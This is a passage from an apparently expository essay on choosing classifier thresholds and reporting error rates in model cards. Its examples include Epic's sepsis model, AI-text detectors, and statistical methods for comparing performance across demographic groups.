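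A cap on the false positive rate suits decisions where a false alarm seriously harms an innocent person, such as an accusation of cheating. The deployer picks the lowest threshold that keeps the rate under, say, 1%. The cap limits the share of innocent people who are flagged, but not the share of accusations that are wrong. If 10 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and a detector catches all of them with a false positive rate of 0.5%, it will also flag about five honest students, and about a third of the accusations will be false.

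Researchers often use Youden's index, which picks the threshold with the largest difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Weighting the two rates equally implicitly counts a miss as (1 − prevalence)/prevalence times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% of essays are AI-written, a missed one counts as nine times as bad as a false accusation, though most universities would want something closer to the opposite.

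### Net benefit and the decision curve

Once a deployer has settled on t, net benefit measures how much good the classifier does at that exchange rate:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of cases tested, and t/(1 − t) is the weight of one false alarm relative to one true positive. Suppose a classifier tested on 1,000 cases with 10% prevalence finds 80 of the 100 positives and raises 200 false alarms. At t = 0.1, each false alarm cancels one ninth of a true positive, so the net benefit is 0.080 − 0.200 × 1/9, or about 0.058. That is as good as finding 58 positives per 1,000 cases with no false alarms. Flagging everyone would give 0.1 − 0.9 × 1/9 = 0, and flagging nobody also gives 0. A perfect classifier would reach 0.1, the prevalence. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that, for a given t, the model with the highest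 net benefit also has the lowest expected loss.

The same calculation can compare two thresholds for one model. The classifier in the example with 10,000 cases found 90 positives with 495 false alarms at its original threshold, and 60 with 99 at a higher one. At t = 0.1, the original threshold is worth 90 − 55 = 35 true positives and the higher one 60 − 11 = 49, so the higher one is better. The original threshold catches 30 more people but raises 396 more false alarms, so it is better only if the deployer considers a miss more than 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

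A developer cannot know how every deployer weighs different errors. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) notes that a decision maker who mainly wants to avoid missed cases will choose a lower threshold than one who mainly wants to avoid needless interventions. A decision curve covers both preferences by plotting the model's net benefit against the threshold t, where the model flags every case that scores t or more. It also plots two simple policies for comparison, flagging nobody and flagging everyone. The line for flagging nobody is flat at zero. The line for flagging everyone starts at the prevalence, falls to zero where t equals the prevalence, and is negative after that. Readers can find their own t on the horizontal axis and check whether the model is above both lines. If it is not, one of the simple policies would do at least as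 well. Poor calibration can push a model below these lines even when it ranks cases well, because the curve treats the model's scores as true probabilities.

*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System* then summarises the whole curve by the area under it. This makes models easy to compare, but good performance at t = 0.8 does not help a hospital that will act at 0.1. *A Consequentialist Critique* discusses the same problem with the Brier score (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome), which in effect averages over all cost ratios. The paper recommends averaging only over the thresholds that matter in practice, such as 5% to 20%.

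Net benefit also gives every false alarm the same weight. On a hospital ward, the twentieth false alarm of the day may do more harm than the first, because by then nurses have begun to ignore the alerts. A card should therefore also give the number of alerts per day or per 100 patients.

### What the area under the ROC curve leaves out

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, but it covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use. If a screening programme can tolerate a false positive rate of at most 5%, only the part of the curve up to that rate is relevant.

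The AUC also does not measure calibration, because halving every score leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. The 2019 calibration paper describes a test of two heart disease risk models on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776. At the 20% threshold, QRISK2 selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham, which overstated risk, selected 206. A health service that chose the model with the higher AUC would have picked NICE Framingham and treated almost twice as many men.

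Other popular summary measures have similar gaps. In a 2024 review, Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures on two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that it rewards correct probabilities, and it should either be purely statistical or take full account of the costs of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria. Only the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate and the positive predictive value, met neither.

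### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, sells a model that gives each patient a sepsis score every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Andrew Wong and other University of Michigan researchers, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. At the hospital's threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested, the model alerted on 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents and other earlier reports, according to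 Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short*.

Because the study published its counts, readers can work out when the alerts were worthwhile. There were 843 true positives and 6,128 false positives, so alerting was better than doing nothing only if a miss was at least 7 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss was more than 17 times as bad, investigating every patient would have been even better. These comparisons overstate the benefit of the alerts, because doctors had already begun treating many of the patients the model correctly flagged. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts.

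Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning that should come before real use. It said a threshold of 6 was fairly low and suited a rapid response team that wanted to "cast a wide net", while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could only have increased the share of missed cases, which was already 67%. Changing the threshold also could not have improved the model's weak ranking of patients.

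The coverage also showed how easily readers misunderstand AUC. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time. By the study's counts, the model was right about 80% of the time, and a rule that never gave an alert would have been right 93%.

The same threshold produced different results elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version of the model in two county emergency departments with a threshold of 6. The model alerted on 5% of 145,885 visits, and its true positive rate for sepsis within six hours was 14.7%.

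Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions at four US health systems, using 227,091 patient visits. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version did better at every site and every threshold. But the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems, as the first four rows of this table show. The other two rows come from separate studies.

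| Health system | Score threshold | Sepsis prevalence | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 60% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 60% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 3.5% | 60% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 60% | 4% | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | 9 | 2.9% | 82% | 19% | 11% |
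| Tufts Medicine | 25 | 3.3% | 62% | 12% | 15% |

The Mass General Brigham figures come from Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, so a hospital cannot directly enter a risk threshold based on the relative harms of false alarms and missed cases into the software. The threshold of 9 best balanced the two error rates. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best balance was at 18, which would still have flagged 36% of them. The model had a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms are given little weight, and its positive predictive value never rose above 50%.

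Dutta and colleagues also reported an expected calibration error of 0.05 and judged the calibration to be relatively poor. Only 2.9% of patients had sepsis, so the typical gap between score and risk was larger than the average risk.

The Tufts figures depend on what counts as one prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) first evaluated each hospitalisation once, using its highest score (for patients with sepsis, the highest in the eight hours before onset). This gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Nurses deal with alerts as they arrive, so the hourly results are closer to their experience. A card for any model that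 scores people repeatedly should state which unit its error rates refer to.

### Text detectors under a cap on false accusations

Detectors of AI-written text are a good test of thresholds set by capping the false positive rate, because a false positive can mean an unfair accusation. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 passages written by people before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four language models write matching passages. They set each detector's threshold to keep its false positive rate at or below a chosen cap, and measured how many AI texts it missed. The ranges below cover the four language models, and the AUC ranges also cover the genres.

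| Detector | AUC | AI texts missed, 0.5% cap | AI texts missed, 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.05% to 0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.984 to 1.000 | 0.8% to 23% | 0.4% to 14% |
| GPTZero | 0.960 to 1.000 | 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 0.40 to 0.78 | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero had an AUC of at least 0.96 but was useless when the false positive rate was capped at 0.5%. Its false positive rate was 0.71%, or about 14 human texts, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Those texts apparently scored as high as the AI texts did, so GPTZero could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, it missed fewer AI texts than OriginalityAI for three of the four language models. A university's choice between the two detectors could therefore depend on whether its cap is 0.5% or 1%, and it could not tell this from their AUCs.

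Jabarian and Imas concluded that only Pangram met a 0.5% cap without losing its ability to detect AI text. This is strong evidence about their corpus, but that corpus has no student essays. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026), an exploratory case study, argues that second-language academic writing has recurring features that make it predictable, which detectors treat as a sign of AI. A university with many international students would need to test whether a detector meets the cap on those students' writing. The AI texts in Jabarian and Imas's corpus also came from models of early to mid-2025, and the results could differ for newer ones.

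The sample size limits how strict a cap on the false positive rate the test can support. Ten false positives in 1,992 texts is a rate of 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 0.9%. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, or one text in 10,000. By the rule of three, even a detector that made no errors on 1,992 human texts could have an actual false positive rate of 0.15%, 15 times that cap.

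### Choosing the threshold on the test set

Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same texts that they used to measure the error rates. This makes the results look better than they would on new texts, as does picking the best of several versions on one test set. For example, suppose a university sets its threshold just above the highest score among 50 human essays, and so reports a false positive rate of zero. A new human essay is as likely as any of the other 50 to have the highest score of the 51, so it has about a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding the threshold. The expected false positive rate is therefore about 2%.

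With 1,992 texts the same calculation gives 0.05%, so the bias in the capped results is probably small. It could matter more where Jabarian and Imas tuned a separate threshold for each genre, since they had only 100 restaurant reviews by people. At its tuned thresholds, OriginalityAI missed at most 4.4% of the texts by Claude Opus 4 in any genre, but at a single threshold of 0.5 it missed 37% of them. Most of this gap probably isn't due to chance, because the best threshold for OriginalityAI ranged from 0.003 for novels to 0.72 for résumés. A deployer who uses one threshold for a mixture of genres would see a miss rate closer to 37%.

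The remedy is again to keep a separate set of cases for the final measurement. If there are too few cases for that, the developer can draw bootstrap samples, choose a new threshold in each, and measure its error rates on the cases that the sample left out. The card should state which data the developer used to choose the threshold.

### Leaving some cases undecided

A classifier can abstain by using two thresholds. It clears cases below the lower one, flags cases above the upper one and refers those in between to a person. Suppose a miss costs C_FN, a false alarm costs C_FP, and a review costs C_R and always gives the right answer. If p is the probability that a case is positive, clearing it has a lower expected cost than reviewing it when p × C_FN is less than C_R, so the lower threshold is C_R/C_FN. Flagging it has a lower expected cost than reviewing it when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than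 C_R, so the upper threshold is 1 − C_R/C_FP. If a miss costs 9, a false alarm costs 1 and a review costs 0.45, the classifier should clear cases below 0.05, flag those above 0.55 and refer the rest. Abstention stops being worthwhile once a review costs 0.9, where the two thresholds meet at 0.1.

Abstention improves the error rates on the remaining cases, so a model card that leaves out the undecided cases can mislead. When Wong and colleagues evaluated Epic's second sepsis model, they followed Epic's advice to discard scores from a patient's first hour in hospital if there was no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. This removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan it removed 30%, and the reported true positive rate of 60% applies only to the other 70%, so the model gave a usable alert for about 42% of all sepsis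 cases there. Doctors may have recognised sepsis in many of the excluded patients without help, but a hospital planning its staffing needs both figures.

Conformal prediction is a general method for deciding when to abstain, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. It uses the same reasoning about ranks as the example of the 51 essays. For a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Take 99 labelled cases that the developer did not use for training.
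2. For each one, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. This is large when the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the limit.
4. For a new case, keep every label whose result is within the limit.

The output can be "positive", "negative", both or occasionally neither, and a deployer can treat anything other than a single label as an abstention. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 cases, its result is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the output includes the correct label at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is poorly calibrated.

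The guarantee applies to the average over all cases, and an output with both labels always contains the correct one. If half the cases get both labels and the overall rate is exactly 90%, single labels are correct only 80% of the time. Because the average also combines positives and negatives, a method that always answers "negative" would meet the guarantee at 1% prevalence. Developers can set separate limits for positives and negatives to get a guarantee for each, but they cannot guarantee the rate for every individual or for a population unlike the one that supplied the 99 cases. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) offers a way to check how the rate varies between kinds of case. Its diagnostics include a calibration error, which it describes as highly dependent on the choice of bins.

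### Who should set the threshold

The deployer knows its own costs, staff and patients, so it has the better claim to choose the threshold. The sepsis results support this, because no single threshold could have suited all four health systems in the 2026 study. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of the second version of its sepsis model. If all four systems had adopted it, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, while the other three would have caught more than 60% but with more false alarms than at their own thresholds.

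The argument for having the developer set the threshold is that many deployers will not do the work needed to choose one. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them locally, and a school that buys a text detector is even less likely to have labelled cases and a statistician. Such buyers will use the default threshold, whatever the manual recommends. A fixed threshold also lets outsiders compare products and hold the developer to its published error rates. Those rates mean little once a customer changes the setting, or changes it back, as police did with a face-search system.

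The worst arrangement is one in which both sides can disown the choice. Michigan's threshold was within Epic's suggested range, but Epic could still blame the results on a lack of tuning. It seems best for the developer to recommend a threshold, state the cost ratio or cap behind it, and publish enough for a deployer to choose another. The deployer should then make the final choice, record its reasons and test the result on its own cases. (Whether different groups of people should have different thresholds is a separate question about fairness.)

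Deployers need results over a range of thresholds, which Mitchell and colleagues intended their slider to show. A static model card can do this nearly as well by listing the true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives at five or ten thresholds. A deployer can use those counts to calculate every error rate, the number of alerts and the net benefit at its own cost ratio. It can also check whether a small change in the threshold would make a large difference, as it did for GPTZero.

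A reasonable objection is that a range encourages people to pick whatever suits them. A salesperson for the classifier in the 10,000-case example could advertise that it catches 90% of positives and that 38% of its flags are correct. Both statements are true, but the first applies to the lower threshold and the second to the higher one, where the classifier catches only 60% of positives. A deployer under pressure to show a low false positive rate could also find a threshold that delivers it and invent a reason afterwards. The smile detector's card came close to this, since its justification for 0.5 was the error rates at that threshold.

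Setting the criteria for a threshold before seeing the results makes it harder to justify a convenient choice afterwards. For example, a hospital can write down how many false alarms it would accept per sepsis case and how many alerts its nurses can handle in a shift before anyone opens the table of results. If no threshold in the table meets both criteria, the hospital has good grounds for not buying the model. Publishing only one threshold would not prevent a convenient choice, because the developer could still make one in private and readers could not tell.

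## Measuring performance for each group

Even a well-chosen threshold can give very different error rates for different groups of people. A disaggregated evaluation quickly reveals a very large gap, but most gaps are smaller and many groups have few cases. The results also depend on choices the developer makes before testing.

### Groups, labels, metrics and data

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for gaps worth investigating. A confirmatory evaluation has to account for everything else that might affect performance, which is so difficult that the paper classes most well-known evaluations as exploratory. A model card should state which kind it reports, because a surprising gap in an exploratory evaluation needs another test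 before anyone draws conclusions from it.

Most evaluations cover a few prominent groups, often already disadvantaged ones, because the classifier's errors may add to existing injustices. Developers can define groups by social categories, such as race and gender, or by visible properties, such as skin tone and glasses. Social categories matter most for discrimination, but their boundaries are contested and vary between countries. Visible properties avoid some of that difficulty, but results by skin tone don't support firm conclusions about race.

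Someone also has to decide who belongs to each group. People can describe themselves, or the developer can rely on official records, hired annotators or another model's predictions. Self-description is especially important where records may be wrong, for example about a person's gender.

The choice of metric determines which harms the table can reveal. If a face-recognition system controls an office door, false positive rates alone would not show whether the door locks out some groups of employees more than others. It also matters whether a gap is expressed as a difference or a ratio. If the false negative rate is 1% for women and 10% for non-binary people, the difference is nine percentage points, but non-binary people are ten times as likely to be locked out. Publishing each group's rate lets readers calculate both.

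Finally, the developer needs data with enough people from every group. Gender Shades, a 2018 study of commercial gender classifiers, found that women with darker skin made up only 7.4% of one existing collection of faces and 4.4% of another. The study built its own test set from official photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A deployer's own records are closer to real use, but they often lack group labels. Collecting new data gives the most control and makes it easiest to ask for consent, but it costs the most and can put an extra burden on disadvantaged groups.

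### Conditions and hidden subgroups

Performance also depends on conditions such as the camera, the hospital or the language of a text, and their effects can differ between groups. Barocas and colleagues point out that poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin. A developer who tests only in good light will miss that gap. Conditions can also create a misleading gap. In 2019 NIST found that face recognition had a higher false negative rate for Asian people than for Black or white people, but noted that differences in the time between the paired photographs might explain this. The best remedy is to test each group under a range of conditions. If that is impossible, the developer can reweight the results so that the groups being compared have similar characteristics, as in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*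 (2025).

A developer can only break results down by attributes that someone has recorded. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied what happens when important subgroups have no label. One of their models detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one. The AUC was 0.94 for those cases but only 0.77 for untreated patients, whose lives could depend on the diagnosis.

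A radiologist found this problem by looking through the model's mistakes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried labelling subtypes in advance. A hip fracture model caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. There were 38 subtle fractures, so the 95% interval for the 90.0% figure runs from about 76% to 96%. In a third approach, the team used an algorithm to sort images with similar features into clusters. In the chest X-rays, 84% of the collapsed lungs in a low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in a high-error cluster. The same method found almost nothing useful in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

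All three approaches can miss things. Experts label only the subtypes they think of, and a reviewer may not notice a rare pattern. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), clustering on a network's own features can miss failures caused by differences in image acquisition, because training teaches the network to ignore irrelevant variation, which can include those differences.

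In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by taking features from a separate, general-purpose image model. On chest X-rays, they found clusters with accuracy below 60%, although it was around 90% in most. They found no group that weak when they broke the results down by recorded attributes, such as age and sex. On photographs of skin lesions, one cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant images had an accuracy of only 5%.

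The 5% figure is easy to misread because the clustering also used the classifier's own predictions. A cluster made up mostly of flagged images would have an accuracy close to the classifier's positive predictive value, which is bound to be low when cancer is rare. The cluster does contain at least about 680 false alarms, which could help a developer find out what causes them. But it is weak evidence that the model fails on a distinct kind of lesion, and 17 malignant images are too few to estimate a miss rate.

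### Why small groups show large gaps

Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten groups, and the developer tests 50 people from each. By chance alone, the best group's measured error rate will be about 4% on average and the worst group's about 17%, a gap of 13 points. A reader would probably conclude that the classifier is biased, even though it is equally accurate for all ten groups.

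Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that all the common summaries of group differences have this upward bias, including the best-to-worst gap, the best-to-worst ratio and the average distance from the mean. The variance between groups is the easiest to correct, because the size of the bias is known:

expected variance of the measured rates = variance of the true rates + average sampling variance

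In the example, the true rates are the same for every group, but each measured rate has a sampling variance of 0.1 × 0.9 / 50, or 0.0018. The measured rates will therefore vary across groups with a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points. Subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the measured rates removes the bias.

An ordinary bootstrap makes the problem worse because resampling adds a second round of chance variation to what is already in the sample. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true accuracy. In 1,000 runs, the bootstrap's 95% intervals never contained the true variance between groups, which was zero, even with the correction above. When the team subtracted both rounds of variation, the intervals contained it 99.7% of the time. They then tested an income classifier on census data, where the smallest age group made up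 0.1% of the test set. The true positive rate seemed to differ between racial groups and between age groups, but after the correction the data were also consistent with no difference.

A developer can avoid much of this by working out in advance how many cases the test needs. For a comparison between two groups with error rates p₁ and p₂, a formula in Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, gives

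cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Detecting a difference between 10% and 15% with that power takes about 685 cases per group (versions of the formula differ by a few cases). With 50 per group, the test would detect it only about 12% of the time.

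For false negative rates, all 685 people must be truly positive, which at 1% prevalence means testing about 68,500 people per group. A developer who can choose whom to test should therefore look for extra positives in the smaller groups instead of sampling each group in proportion to its size.

Some groups are too small for a test to detect discrimination. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the minimum size in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a classifier turns down 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, even if the classifier turns down every one of them. This is because a fair classifier would turn down all 35 by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), and would turn down everyone in a smaller group more often.

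### What "no significant difference" means

A classifier may perform worse for one group even when a test finds no significant difference, but developers sometimes report such a result as if it showed equal performance. Suppose a classifier makes 20 errors on 200 men (10%) and 26 on 200 women (13%). The difference is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from an error rate 3 points lower for women to one 9 points higher. The test is too small to rule out either equal performance or a serious gap.

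In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) compared a hospital model's false negative rates across 32 groups and found no detectable variation. But the intervals were so wide that they concluded the samples were too small, and they warned against reading the result as evidence of equal performance.

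To show that two groups have similar error rates, the developer needs an equivalence test. The developer chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable gap, and tests whether the data rule out a larger one. With a margin of 5 points, this takes two tests, one for whether the gap is below 5 points in each direction. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% interval for the difference that lies entirely between −5 and +5. For the men and women above, that interval runs from about −2 to +8, so the developer has not shown equivalence.

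With 2,000 people in each group and error rates of 10% and 12%, the 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points. The difference is statistically significant, but the classifier still passes the equivalence test because the whole interval is within the margin. If both true error rates are 10%, the developer needs about 620 cases per group for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points, and about 3,850 with a margin of 2 points.

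Researchers disagree about whether an audit should use a fixed limit on the size of a gap. Ferrara and colleagues object that a limit such as 20 points treats a group of 10 people the same as a group of 10,000. They propose counting a gap as a violation whenever it is statistically significant. This prevents false alarms about tiny groups, but in a very large group even a gap of half a point would count.

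In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) keep the tolerance but account for uncertainty by calculating a lower confidence limit for the true gap. If this limit is above the tolerance, the auditor can declare a violation. If it is between zero and the tolerance, there is good evidence of a gap but not of an unacceptable one. If it is zero, the data do not establish any gap in that direction. None of these results shows that the gap is small enough, which would require an upper confidence limit below the tolerance. This approach seems better than a bare significance test, as long as the auditor sets the tolerance before seeing the data. A confidence interval for the gap is more useful still, because readers can compare it with their own tolerance.

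Intervals also show readers when a pass could easily have been a fail. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used one language model to classify people's employment status with two kinds of arithmetic. At high precision, the shares of men and women it selected differed by 5.7 percentage points, which failed a limit of 5. In a common lower-precision setting, the gap was 4.2 points, which passed. However, the model also selected more people overall in that setting, 54% instead of 45%, and it failed when Zhang and Chu adjusted it to select the same number as at high precision. Whenever changing the arithmetic reversed a verdict at the original thresholds, the sampling interval already included the limit.

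### Testing many groups at once

A developer who compares ten groups with a reference group on two error rates runs 20 tests. If the tests are independent and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests and so requires a p-value below 0.0025 for each. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference.)

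The correction makes real gaps harder to find. With 685 cases per group, the chance of telling 10% from 15% falls from 80% to about 41%, and restoring it to 80% takes about 1,300 cases per group. Adding more groups to the table therefore makes the developer less likely to detect a problem in any one of them. A developer could hide a gap by testing many irrelevant groups and applying a strict correction.

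The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which here means the expected share of flagged groups that the auditor should not have flagged. With a limit of 5%, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 5% × 1/m, the second with 5% × 2/m and so on, where m is the number of tests.
3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and flag that group and every group before it.

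Suppose ten groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.020, 0.035 and six above 0.05. Without correction, the developer would flag four groups. The Bonferroni correction lowers the limit to 0.005, so the developer would flag one. The first three Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015, so the developer would flag two. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also suits intersectional tables, where the same person appears under "women", "over 65" and "women over 65". *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that, with large samples, the procedure controls the false discovery rate for overlapping groups when each outcome is simply right or wrong.

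Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on what happens after a group is flagged. A regulator who may fine a company needs strong protection against false alarms, while a developer deciding where to collect more data can tolerate several. Tang and colleagues offer a strict test for certifying violations and a more sensitive one for early warnings. For a model card, it seems best to name a few important comparisons in advance and correct for those, then publish uncorrected intervals for all the other groups and state how many of these groups there were.

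### Borrowing strength from related groups

Small groups are common even in fairly large test sets. Herlihy and colleagues sampled 5,000 patients and divided them by race, age and gender into 32 groups. Eight groups had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. There were only six Hispanic women over 80. Developers usually leave such groups out or merge them into "other". Partial pooling offers an alternative, by combining a group's own result with results from everyone else. A simple version, known as empirical Bayes, works like this:

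1. Calculate each group's raw error rate and its sampling variance, σ², which is larger for smaller groups.
2. Estimate the variance of the true rates between groups, τ², by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the raw rates.
3. Give each group a weight of τ²/(τ² + σ²), which is close to 1 for large groups and close to 0 for small ones.
4. Estimate the group's rate as the overall average plus the weight times the difference between the raw rate and that average.

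Suppose the average error rate is 10% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, so τ² is 0.0009. A group of 25 people with 6 errors has a raw rate of 24%. Its sampling variance is 0.1 × 0.9 / 25 = 0.0036, using the average rate. Its weight is therefore 0.2, and its pooled estimate is 10 + 0.2 × 14 = 12.8%. A group of 900 with the same raw rate has a weight of 0.9 and a pooled estimate of 22.6%.

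Pooling reduces random error but adds bias towards the average. If the small group's true rate is 13%, the raw estimate is typically off by 6.7 points and the pooled one by 2.8. But if the true rate is 24%, the raw estimate is typically off by 8.5 points and the pooled one by 11.3, nearly always on the low side. Pooling therefore helps most small groups but works worst for those with unusually poor results, which are the groups a disaggregated evaluation is meant to find.

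Herlihy and colleagues reduce this bias by using data mainly from similar groups. Their regression predicts each group's rate from its race, age and gender, and from clinical information such as previous hospital visits. An estimate for older Hispanic women can then draw on data from other older patients, other Hispanic patients and other women. The regression also has a separate term for each exact combination, so it can represent a group that differs from all similar groups. A penalty pulls every term towards zero unless the data support it. With no penalty, the method returns the raw rates, and with a very large one it gives every group the same rate. The team chose the penalty by cross-validation, fitting the regression on part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

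To test the method, they took a model that predicts readmission and treated its rates across 73,988 hospital admissions of people with diabetes as the true rates. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and tried to recover those rates. Their regression and two simpler forms of pooling, including empirical Bayes, were much more accurate than raw rates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's confidence intervals had about the right coverage and were up to 20% narrower than ordinary ones. A 20% reduction is useful, equivalent to having about 50% more cases, but an estimate from six patients would still be imprecise.

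In the earlier *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) instead modelled the classifier's scores within each group and calculated the error rates from that model. They tested this method on simulated heart-disease data and the same diabetes records, and also found the largest gains in small groups. But when the simulated scores depended on combinations of attributes, using a model without those combinations gave a much less accurate estimate of the AUC than calculating it directly from the raw data. Checks on held-out data revealed the problem, and the team recommended using the raw estimates when a model fails such checks.

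Miller and colleagues reported that their intervals were slightly overconfident. Herlihy and colleagues later found that the coverage of those intervals was well below the stated level, and that the point estimates were less accurate than those from the other three pooling methods they compared. Their ranking may not hold everywhere, because they were testing their own method against a rival on one medical dataset. The advantage of pooling over raw rates has broader support. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from pairs of identical clinical trials that pooled subgroup estimates can predict results better than standard ones.

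Newer methods try to control how much each group's estimate borrows from other groups' data. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of school assessments, adjusts the amount to the data, which should limit the harm from borrowing across dissimilar groups. The clinical-trials comparison distinguishes models that handle one attribute at a time from models that include all attributes together.

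Pooling cannot correct for a small number of independent people. Herlihy and colleagues also analysed 4,282 speech-recognition test recordings from only 105 speakers. They found evidence that race and gender had a combined effect beyond their separate ones when they treated each recording as independent. That evidence disappeared when they averaged each speaker's results first, although the separate effects remained.

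If a developer publishes only pooled estimates, readers have to trust a pooling model that they cannot check and that makes most gaps between groups look smaller. Publishing only raw rates will raise many false alarms. The developer can avoid both problems by putting the raw counts next to the pooled estimates in the card and listing the attributes used in the pooling.

### Missing, inferred and suppressed data

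Many developers have no demographic data on the people in their test sets. Supporters of collecting it argue that developers must know who belongs to each group to find a gap between groups. Opponents reply that a dataset of people's race, disability or sexuality can cause harm if someone leaks or misuses it. Barocas and colleagues add that some people may not want an evaluation at all, whatever its benefits, which raises the question of who gets to decide. A reasonable compromise is to ask volunteers for their demographic data, store it apart from other records and delete it after the test. Volunteers may differ from people who decline, so the card should include a separate line of results for people whose group is unknown.

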